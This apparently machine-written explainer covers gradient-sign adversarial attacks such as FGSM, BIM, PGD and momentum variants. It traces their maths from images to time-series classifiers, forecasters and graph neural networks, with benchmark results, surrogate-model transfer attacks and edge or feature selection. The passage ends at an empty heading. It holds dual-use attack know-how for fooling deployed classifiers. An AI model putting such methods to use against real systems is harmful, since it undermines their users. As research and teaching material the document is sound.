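# Gradient-sign attacks such as FGSM on time series and graphs, and whether they carry over from image classification

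## Gradient-sign attacks on images, and what changes with time series and graphs

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a way to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by changing its input very slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as an attack on image classifiers. It takes little computation and about one line of code, and other researchers soon tried it on time series, such as a day of electricity readings, and graphs, such as a network of papers that cite one another. The method depends on several properties of images, some of which time series and graphs lack.

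### Loss, gradient and adversarial example

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel or three per pixel in colour, and returns a probability for every class. During training, a loss function J(x, y) scores each prediction against the true class y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

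To do that, the attacker needs the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value alone increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

An adversarial example is an altered input that stays close to the original but that the model gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, which acts on a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. The budget limits how far the altered input may be from the original. For FGSM it is a maximum change per value, so every pixel may move by at most ε, or ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class to get any wrong answer, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class the attacker has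 chosen.

### The sign step

FGSM is a single update:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry but not its size, so a pixel goes up by ε if its entry is positive and down by ε if it is negative.

In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a photograph of a panda became a "gibbon" to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, after a change of ε = 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used a far larger ε of 0.25, and a simple softmax classifier then got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. (Their defence of the large number is that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people still read the digits easily.)

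The sign comes straight out of the budget. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is entry i of the gradient. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. This budget ties no value to any other, so the attacker can settle each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best δᵢ is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|, so the best step overall is ε · sign(g), and the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves exactly as far as a pixel with a huge one, because moving it uses up nothing.

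Another budget gives another best step. Suppose the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Spending on one pixel now leaves less for the rest, and the best step runs along the gradient itself, ε · g/‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call this version the fast gradient method, without the "sign". If the limit applies to the sum of all absolute changes, the whole allowance goes to the one value with the largest |gᵢ|. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general rule: to first order, the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, a measure of length that mathematicians pair with the one in the budget. For a gradient of (3, −1, 0.2) and a limit of 0.1:

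| Budget | Best step | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each value moves by at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.42 |
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | (0.095, −0.032, 0.006) | 0.32 |
| Absolute changes sum to at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

These rises can't be used to rank the attacks, since 0.1 means something different in each row. The limit on the sum is the most similar to the graph setting, because an attacker who can change only a limited number of edges also has to pick a few entries.

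### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attack's success with a linear model. Let the model's score be w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. The gradient of the score is w, so a sign step shifts the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With ε = 0.1 and an average |w| of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.1 × 0.01 × 500 = 0.5 for an input of 500 values, but by only 0.024 for an input of 24 values. No value changes by more than 0.1 in either case, but the changes add up over more values in the longer input. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* that ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 values, was the second hardest to attack of 85 standard datasets.

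Random noise of the same size has much less effect than the sign step. If each value moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.01 × √500, or about 0.022, for 500 values and about 0.005 for 24. The sign step is about 22 times as strong as noise on the longer input and 5 times as strong on the shorter one. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the same square-root relation for linear classifiers when size is measured as Euclidean length. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 input values withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial change that makes it misclassify.

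Comparing 0.5 with 0.024 overstates how much harder short inputs are to attack, because it assumes an average weight of 0.01 at both lengths. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d. The shift then grows as √d, rather than in proportion to d as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. If the 500-value model has an average weight of 0.01, a 24-value model would have about 0.046, and the sign step would shift its score by 0.11. Short inputs are still harder to attack, but by a factor of about 4.6 rather than 21. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for networks at initialisation. In their experiments it persisted through training, although strong regularisation (a penalty on large gradients) weakened and eventually removed it.

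For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change the budget permits. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build modern networks to behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train, and that this near-linearity causes adversarial examples. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the premise that these networks are nearly linear. Many networks divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function inside each one. The FGSM image lay many regions away from the original, and the line towards it crossed regions more densely than lines in random directions did.

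So the network is not one linear function between the two images. The attack can still work if the loss rises overall along the step, and experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it usually does when the change is too small to see.

### Repeating the step: BIM, PGD and momentum

When ε is larger, the gradient at the starting image becomes a poor guide to the loss at the far end of the step. The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

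x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε. Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and took 20 steps for ε = 16. They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet images. The single step halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 at the smallest ε, 2, but raising ε had little further effect until it reached 32. For ε below 48, BIM fooled the classifier more often than the single step did, with much finer changes to the image.

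Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe every attack of this family as an attempt to solve one problem: find the δ in an allowed set S that makes J(x + δ, y) largest. Their update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where Π moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. With a limit of ε per value, Π is the same operation as clipping. The starting point is x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε. An attacker can therefore run PGD many times on one image. Mądry and colleagues did so from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss although their end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much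 worse points than PGD does.

Attack names vary from paper to paper. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), iterated FGSM takes T steps of size ε/T, so it stays within the budget without the clipping that PGD needs.

Momentum addresses a different weakness. Repeated steps can fit the perturbation so closely to one model that it fails on any other. The version from Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM, carries a running total m of the past gradients, starting from zero:

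mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values puts the gradients from different steps on one scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients carries into each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iteration. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3, where FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and both iterated methods on 100%. When they tested the same altered images on a second network, Inception v4, FGSM's images fooled it 28.2% of the time, the plain iteration's 22.8% and the momentum version's 48.8%. Cross-model transfer means that a perturbation computed on one model also fools another.

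### Time series

A time series is an ordered list of real values, and it can record several variables at each moment. In time-series classification, the model assigns one label to the whole series. In an example from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, a small perturbation to the light spectrum of coffee beans changed the label from Robusta to the more valuable Arabica. The symbols in the FGSM formula mean the same thing here as for images, with measurements in place of pixels.

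Forecasting changes the output. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, set it out as follows. The model takes the last L values, the lookback window, and predicts the next H values, the horizon. The usual loss is the mean squared error,

J = (1/H) Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

where ŷₕ is the forecast for step h and yₕ is what then happened. The y in the attack formula is now a stretch of the future. The inputs also overlap. Sliding the window along a series of 1,000 points one step at a time, with L = 96 and H = 24, produces 881 pairs of input and target, and a single recorded value can sit in as many as 96 of the inputs.

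### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. A second table, X, holds the features of each node. Most attacks on graphs concern node classification, where a few nodes in one large graph have known labels and the model predicts the labels of the others. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its features might record which words appear in it, and its label is its topic.

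A graph neural network makes that prediction by letting each node collect information from its neighbours, layer after layer. The standard example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, write its two-layer form as

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W₁) · W₂)

Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from each node to itself and each entry scaled down according to how many edges its two nodes have. The product ÂX replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. The learned matrix W₁ mixes these sums, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second round repeats this with W₂, but uses softmax instead of ReLU to produce class probabilities. The prediction for a node therefore depends on every node up to two edges away.

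All of this is smooth enough to differentiate. If the attacker relaxes the entries of the adjacency matrix A to real numbers between 0 and 1, backpropagation returns a gradient for every possible edge, including edges that do not exist yet. But that gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, which the actual graph does not allow because each edge is either present or absent.

### What the attacker can see

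Computing ∇ₓJ requires access to the model. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, but papers define it differently, so the term is useful only if a paper also states what the attacker lacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an attacker who lacks the model's parameters but has the training labels, and so can train a surrogate model and take gradients from that. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker who has full access to the model while training a generator of adversarial examples, and afterwards no longer needs the model.

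None of these levels specifies whether the attacker knows the y in the formula. Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, but not necessarily the true answer for a new input.

### Four tests of whether a method carries over

Images are convenient to attack, partly because the attacker can usually tell the true label of a photograph by looking at it. Pixel values are also close to continuous. With 256 brightness levels, a change of one level is small, and NIST notes that gradient methods therefore apply to images directly. A classifier takes one image of fixed size at a time, so altering one doesn't affect its answers for the others. People also overlook small changes. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 in their later experiments because viewers see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all.

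Time series have continuous values, as images do, but their windows overlap, and the true value being forecast is not yet known when the attacker needs it. Graphs differ more from images because their edges are discrete and their nodes depend on one another, so an attacker can change the prediction for one node by altering only other nodes. Nobody can inspect a network of thousands of nodes by eye, either. Zügner and colleagues concluded from the discreteness of graphs that gradient-based approaches "are not suited" to them. That was too strong, since Jin and colleagues list several later attacks that use gradients to choose edges, but discreteness does explain why those attacks needed extra steps.

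It follows that "FGSM works on time series" or "PGD works on graphs" can mean quite different things. Four tests separate them.

1. The attacker can compute the formula. This requires a loss and its gradient with respect to everything the attacker may change. The bar is low, because software returns a gradient for an edge whether or not the number is any guide to adding or removing it.

2. The attack does more harm than random noise of equal size. On images it easily does. For graphs, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, built a crude baseline that uses no gradients and picks edges by the degree and features of the nodes they touch. With one change allowed per target node, the baseline made an ordinary GCN misclassify 13.2% of targets on the citation network Cora, against 27.9% to 32.1% for three gradient-based attacks (FGA, PGD and PR-BCD). On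 another network, CiteSeer, with a defended model, the baseline reached 4.7% and the graph version of PGD 3.1%. Both figures varied by two to four points between runs, so in that setting the gradient bought nothing measurable.

3. The attack needs no information that the attacker cannot have. That covers the target's gradients, its training data and the true answer. An attack on a forecaster can beat random noise by a wide margin and still depend on future values that nobody possesses.

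4. The changed input is valid and hard to notice. An image needs only legal pixel values and a small ε. A graph needs edges that are wholly present or wholly absent, and a series needs one value for each moment, whichever window the model happens to be using. Someone must also be able to make the change. As *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions, many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that a real adversary may not have. A spammer can add links from accounts the spammer controls, but has no way to delete a friendship between two strangers.

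## Sign attacks on time-series classifiers

FGSM needs no changes to run on a time-series classifier, but how effective it would be was unclear until 2019, when Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on 85 datasets. They knew of only one earlier attack on such classifiers, which used a single simulated dataset.

### One network design, 85 datasets

The datasets come from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that includes heartbeats, engine noise, food spectra and household electricity readings. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet, a convolutional network that slides short filters along the series, on each dataset. The network has nine convolutional layers, followed by a layer that averages each of the 128 final filter outputs over time, and then a softmax.

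They altered only the test series, with ε = 0.1, and put the network's predicted class into the loss in place of the true one. The archive's series come scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so each value could move by a tenth of a standard deviation. (People notice a bent curve more easily than a few changed pixels, as *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) points out.)

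FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the results table that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues posted with their code shows that these are percentage points. On Beef, a set of meat spectra, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 20.0%, which the paper gives as a 56.7% reduction. Across all 85 datasets, the ResNet's average accuracy in the table is 83.2% on the original series, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM. The BIM drop is therefore 55.9 points, one less than the paper's figure. FGSM removed 52% of the original accuracy and BIM removed 67%.

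BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM on 77 datasets, less on four, and equally on the other four. Its advantage varies widely. On wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacture, FGSM cut accuracy only from 99.8% to 86.6%, while BIM cut it to 7.3%. On Ham, which holds spectra of Spanish and French hams, FGSM cut accuracy to 21.0% and BIM to 20.0%. BIM needs a backward pass for every step, whereas FGSM needs only one in total and can alter readings as they arrive.

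Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same size, so their averages do not show how much of the loss of accuracy came from using the gradient and how much from disturbing the series at all. Results on some individual datasets do show an effect of the gradient. Ham has two classes of about equal size, so a classifier reduced to guessing by noise would still be right about half the time. The ResNet was right only 21% of the time, so the perturbation must have pushed series towards the other class. The same reasoning applies to FordA, where the classifier detects whether an engine has a certain fault and FGSM reduced its accuracy to 33.9%. It does not apply to Coffee, where accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, about what guessing would give.

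On one dataset, DiatomSizeReduction, FGSM raised the ResNet's test accuracy from 30.1% to 46.7%. The original accuracy was low because the network had badly overfitted the dataset, which is the smallest in the archive. The attack pushes each series away from the class the network predicted, and most of those predictions were wrong, so some series probably landed in the right class by accident.

### Short series and simulated series

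FGSM lowered accuracy on ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 values per series, by only 3.4 points. Both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to do much damage on this dataset.

The effect is roughly as large as the square-root rule for series length predicts. Under that rule, the shift in the score grows as ε√d for a series of d values, so a step of 0.3 on 24 values shifts the score as much as a step of 0.1 on 216. Accuracy on Strawberry, whose series have 235 values, collapsed at a step of 0.1.

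Length explains much less among the other datasets:

| Dataset | Values per series | Original accuracy (%) | After FGSM (%) | After BIM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| synthetic_control | 60 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Two_Patterns | 128 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 99.3 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| Strawberry | 235 | 96.2 | 21.9 | 3.8 |
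| FordA | 500 | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 720 | 78.9 | 40.5 | 21.9 |

Shorter time series aren't necessarily safer from FGSM. The attack reduced accuracy by less than two points on Two_Patterns, but it removed nearly all accuracy on TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeat recordings that are a third shorter. Accuracy also fell less on the longest series in the table than on series a fifth as long.

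Three simulated datasets, Two_Patterns, synthetic_control and CBF, are among the six that were hardest to attack. In simulated datasets, a program draws the series to match shapes that a person has defined. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the classes differ in broad shapes that a change too small to see cannot disguise. This explanation can't hold for simulated data in general, because the attacks worked well on two other simulated datasets: FGSM reduced accuracy from 100% to 53.9% on ShapeletSim and from 96.6% to 33.0% on MALLAT.

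### Why one large step can fail

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied ε on FordA. As ε increased, BIM drove accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM stopped fooling the network. They attribute this to FGSM moving every value by the full ε, even where so large a move does not help. BIM can change a value by any amount from −ε to +ε.

Curvature, the change in the loss's slope along the way, explains why a large move can stop helping. Suppose that, along the direction of the sign step, the loss starts with a slope of 4, and that the slope falls by 40 for each unit travelled. After a step of size ε the loss has risen by

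4ε − 20ε²

With ε = 0.1 the loss rises by 0.2, the most it can in this direction. With ε = 0.2 it returns to its starting value. With ε = 0.3 it ends 0.6 lower than at the start, so the network is more confident in its original answer than before the attack. BIM computes a fresh gradient at every step, so it can change the direction of individual values when the slope reverses. A larger ε therefore gives BIM more room, whereas FGSM has to move every value by the full ε in the direction it chose at the start.

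Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, had traced this kind of failure a year earlier, on speech. Their target was DeepSpeech, a network that turns a recording into text, and they wanted it to output a phrase of their choosing. DeepSpeech splits the sound into 50 frames a second and gives a probability for every character in every frame. Its loss, called CTC, is the negative logarithm of the probability of a whole phrase, summed over all the ways of spreading the phrase's characters across the frames. For a chosen phrase t the attacker wants this loss to go down, so the sign step becomes

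x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Carlini and Wagner tracked the loss along the sign direction and along the straight line to an altered recording that they already knew to work. Close to the original recording, the loss fell faster along the sign direction. It then levelled off and never got below 10, the level at which DeepSpeech starts to output the chosen phrase, whereas it did get below 10 along the other line. They attribute this to the nonlinear conversion of sound into frequency features and the many rounds of recurrent layers that follow.

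Their iterative attack did not have this problem. It minimised the loss and the size of the change together, for up to 5,000 steps. It succeeded for all ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and the change peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording, or at about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude.

FGSM worked on DeepSpeech for untargeted attacks, where any wrong transcription counts as success, but failed for targeted ones, which must produce a given phrase. Iterative methods also succeeded at untargeted attacks, with less distortion. One second of sound holds 16,000 values, so a single sign step has many ways to change some character, but a targeted attack has to get every character right at once.

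Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted errors were of little use, since a misspelt word rarely helps an attacker. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) uses such errors to make speech recognisers mistranscribe audio tests meant for people. It alters the audio mainly with PGD, but also tries FGSM, which needs less computation. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linearity explanation of adversarial examples fails for audio, but they called their evidence preliminary. Results on FordA suggest a weaker conclusion, since the single-step attack did well there at ε = 0.1 and failed only at larger ε.

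### Recurrent, transformer and self-supervised classifiers

Later studies have tried the same attacks on other architectures. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, compared FGSM with a ten-step iterated version, which has no random start and so is not PGD. They attacked three kinds of classifier on three two-class UCR datasets: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads the series one value at a time; PatchTST, a transformer; and ResCNN, a convolutional network with residual connections. Their ε was 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times that of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. They report the fooling rate, the share of test series whose predicted class changed, whether or not the original prediction was right. Each cell gives the rate for one step and then for ten:

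| Classifier | PowerCons (%) | GunPoint (%) | Strawberry (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 36.1 / 11.3 | 53.3 / 82.0 | 82.4 / 87.3 |
| PatchTST | 38.2 / 67.4 | 87.6 / 96.9 | 62.9 / 89.3 |
| ResCNN | 38.2 / 88.7 | 6.4 / 98.9 | 22.7 / 96.9 |

Ten steps changed 98.9% of ResCNN's predictions on GunPoint, although FGSM alone changed very few. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cut their ResNet's accuracy on the same dataset from 99.3% to 31.3% with a single step of 0.1. The two networks differ, but both are residual convolutional networks, and the larger step used on ResCNN had far less effect. FGSM also became less effective on FordA as ε grew, so overshooting is the most likely cause.

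The LSTM on PowerCons goes the other way: ten steps changed fewer predictions than one. Baronov and colleagues simply call the iterated attack weak on this target. A repeated attack can stall where the gradient is tiny or keeps changing sign, while one long step jumps past the spot. The low figure is not a sign of a robust network, because another attack did much better. Baronov and colleagues had also trained a second network to generate perturbations, and its iterative form changed 67.4% of the LSTM's predictions on PowerCons. (They describe the setting as black-box, but their main generator learns by backpropagating through the target, so the attacker needs the target's gradients during training.)

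*GENADA* reports no results for attacks on state-space classifiers, which summarise a long series in a running state. It uses the state-space model S4 only to generate perturbations.

A third group of classifiers learns features from unlabelled series and then fits a small classifier on top. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) attacked three of these self-supervised models on 128 UCR datasets with ε = 0.1, the budget Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. The losses were much smaller. The most robust model, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% of its original accuracy under any of the attacks. Another model, Series2Vec, lost at most about 10% under FGSM, compared with 52% for the ResNet on 85 of the archive's datasets.

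Kroll credits TS2Vec's training, which compares representations of the same moment at several time scales. But two of Kroll's results suggest that the gradient attacks may have been too weak. Series2Vec was especially vulnerable to a single fixed perturbation, added to every series, that an evolutionary search had found without using gradients. An attacker who can tailor a change to each series should do at least as well, given a good gradient. For the third model, TS-TCC, BIM was the weakest attack, weaker even than FGSM. As Kroll defines them, BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start, so the original series was apparently a poor place to start following the gradient. Kroll also ran each combination of attack, model and dataset only once. The thesis is therefore good evidence that these models resist a standard sign attack at ε = 0.1, but weaker evidence that they would resist a determined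 attacker.

### Fooling a second network

An attacker without the target's gradients may still have another network trained for the same task. To test whether that is enough, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues gave a fully convolutional network (FCN) the test series they had altered to fool the ResNet. The FCN's average accuracy was about 81% on the original series, and it fell by 38.2 points with the FGSM perturbations and 42.8 points with the BIM perturbations.

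FGSM's perturbations harmed the FCN nearly as much as the ResNet, by 38.2 points against 43.2. BIM's lost more of their effect in the transfer, falling from 55.9 points on the ResNet to 42.8 on the FCN, which fits the idea that repeated steps adapt a perturbation to one model. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found this loss large enough that plain iteration fooled the second network less often than FGSM did. On time series, BIM still did more harm than FGSM to the FCN, and the difference was statistically significant.

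This was an easy test because the FCN and the ResNet learned from the same training series and have very similar designs, with filters of the same three lengths and the same averaging over time. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their attacker lacks only the FCN's parameters and still has its training data.

Even so, cross-model transfer was much weaker than average on some datasets. On wafer, the BIM series that cut the ResNet's accuracy from 99.8% to 7.3% lowered the FCN's only from 99.7% to 81.2%. On FordB, another set of engine recordings, the ResNet fell from 91.1% to 14.3% and the FCN from 88.2% to 67.7%.

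To remove the shared data, Kroll gave the attacker 15% of each dataset's training series to train a surrogate and withheld those series from the target. PGD perturbations computed on the surrogates still worked. Against Series2Vec, they did more damage than FGSM with the model's own gradients, which was the weakest attack of all, so taking many steps mattered more for this model than using its own gradients.

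### Classifiers that have no gradient

Some classifiers have no gradient that a sign attack can use. A standard example for time series is 1-NN DTW, which gives a new series the label of the closest training series. It measures distance with dynamic time warping, which first stretches and squeezes the two series along the time axis to align them as well as possible. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, and when it does, the label jumps. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined, so the sign formula gives no direction in which to change the input.

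Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got round this with a surrogate. Their attack has four steps.

1. Run the target classifier on a set of series and record its answers.
2. Train a small neural network, the student, to give the same answers. This is called distillation.
3. Compute the student's input gradient for the class the attacker wants, and feed it together with the series into a generator network. The generator learns to output a series that stays close to the original and that the student puts in the wanted class.
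4. Give the altered series to the real classifier, and count those that it used to get right and now gets wrong.

Karim and colleagues tested two levels of access. In one, the attacker sees only the target's labels, and in the other it also gets a score for every class. 1-NN DTW doesn't produce class scores, so they made their own by taking the distance to the nearest training series of each class, negating it and applying a softmax to the results.

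Giving the attack scores as well as labels made no significant difference to the number of successes against 1-NN DTW on 42 UCR datasets. On FordA, the attack succeeded on 249 series with labels alone and on 247 with scores. Karim and colleagues succeeded on far more FordA series, 796, when they attacked an FCN directly, using its own gradient instead of a student's.

When the attacker had only labels, though, their tables show more successes against 1-NN DTW than against the FCN on 32 of the 42 datasets. A classifier that cannot be differentiated is therefore no safer than a neural network whose gradients are hidden, at least against this attack.

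Karim and colleagues use a trained generator instead of a sign step, so their attack is not FGSM. Its changes are also much larger than those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. A sign step with ε = 0.1 changes a series by a mean squared amount of 0.01, while Karim and colleagues report around 0.1 for many datasets against 1-NN DTW, so their typical change to a value was about three times as large. They say that all 42 datasets were vulnerable, but on Trace the attack on 1-NN DTW found no adversarial series until they changed the target class. It then found nine using only labels and three using scores.

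## Choosing which edges or node features of a graph to change

An attacker can change a graph's node features or its edges. Continuous features are easier to change because a sign step works on them as it does on pixels. Edges and binary features need a different rule.

### Features that can take any value

For continuous features the attack is FGSM with the feature table X in place of the image:

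X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

A node's prediction depends on its neighbours' features, so an attacker can also perturb the nodes around a target without changing the target.

A simplified GCN from Zügner and colleagues shows how much the neighbours matter. They drop the ReLU from the two-layer network, so the class scores of a target node v are row v of Â²XW, where W is a single weight matrix. If the attacker wants class c to overtake the current class c₀, the gradient for feature i of node u is

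[Â²]ᵥᵤ · (Wᵢc − Wᵢc₀)

The first factor is the weight with which node u's features reach the target after two rounds of averaging. It is never negative, so the sign step pushes feature i in the same direction at every node with a nonzero weight. If a target has three neighbours that have no other links, the weights are 0.44 for the target and 0.27 for each neighbour. When the attacker perturbs all four nodes by the same ε, 65% of the shift in the score comes from the neighbours.

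Liu, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *EIGNN*, ran FGSM and PGD on the node features of three small networks of university web pages. They compared H2GCN, a network with a few layers, with IGNN and their own EIGNN, which both behave like networks of infinite depth. On the Cornell pages, accuracy was as follows, with FGSM first and PGD second in each cell:

| Model | No attack (%) | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
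| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H2GCN | 82.2 | 79.5 / 83.0 | 26.5 / 65.1 | 2.2 / 25.7 |
| IGNN | 61.4 | 61.1 / 61.1 | 60.5 / 60.5 | 57.3 / 57.8 |
| EIGNN | 85.1 | 85.1 / 85.1 | 84.1 / 84.1 | 72.7 / 73.2 |

The sign step carries over here, at least against H2GCN. Liu and colleagues suggest that the infinite-depth models held up better because they rely less on a node's immediate neighbourhood. PGD did far less damage to H2GCN than the single sign step did, even though several well-chosen steps should do at least as much, so the PGD steps were probably too small or too few.

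Whether those values of ε are small depends on the scale of the features. For images, researchers have settled on sizes of change that people do not notice. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, point out that node features have no such agreed threshold, so any choice of ε is a rule of thumb.

Kong and colleagues used the sign step to improve a model rather than to attack it. Their method, FLAG, perturbs node features during training:

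1. Add random noise of up to α to the features of every node.
2. Run the network on the perturbed features and backpropagate once, which gives gradients for both the weights and the noise.
3. Move the noise by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient, at the labelled nodes and at their neighbours.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 three times in all, then update the weights with the average of the three weight gradients.

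FLAG has no ε and no clipping, so the number of steps and the step size α limit how large the noise can get. Unlabelled nodes may get a larger α than labelled ones.

On ogbn-products, a large network of products, FLAG raised the test accuracy of a graph attention network from 79.45% to 81.76%. The gain on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, was only 0.06 points for the same model and 0.30 for a GCN. On ogbn-proteins, which has no node features of its own, training with FLAG made a GCN slightly worse. These results show that sign steps on features take little enough computation to use on large graphs. They are all on unperturbed data, so they don't show whether the trained models resist an attack.

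### Features that are yes or no

In many citation networks, each node feature is 1 if a certain word appears in a paper and 0 if it doesn't. Adding 0.1 to such a feature gives a value that no real paper could have, so the attacker has to add or remove whole words.

Zügner and colleagues do this with the gradient given above. They look for the entry with the largest absolute gradient that points in a possible direction, meaning a positive gradient for a missing word or a negative one for a word already there. In the simplified GCN the score is linear in X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a word. (That is true only once the attacker has fixed which wrong class to push towards.)

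They also let an attack insert a word only if it has appeared often enough alongside the words the paper already contains. Without this rule, their attack put "david" into papers on neural networks and "chemical" into papers on probabilistic models, although neither word had occurred in any abstract of the class it was added to.

*Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) combines selection with the sign step. Its feature attack picks a few influential nodes, then finds the K features with the largest absolute gradient, summed over all nodes, and moves only those features by a fixed amount λ in the direction of the sign. The budget counts altered entries, so changing K features on each of r nodes uses rK entries.

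That count does not limit λ. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes the same difficulty. Its attack extends easily to binary features, but continuous features are hard to fit into a budget that is a whole number of changes.

### Why FGSM has no usable step for edges

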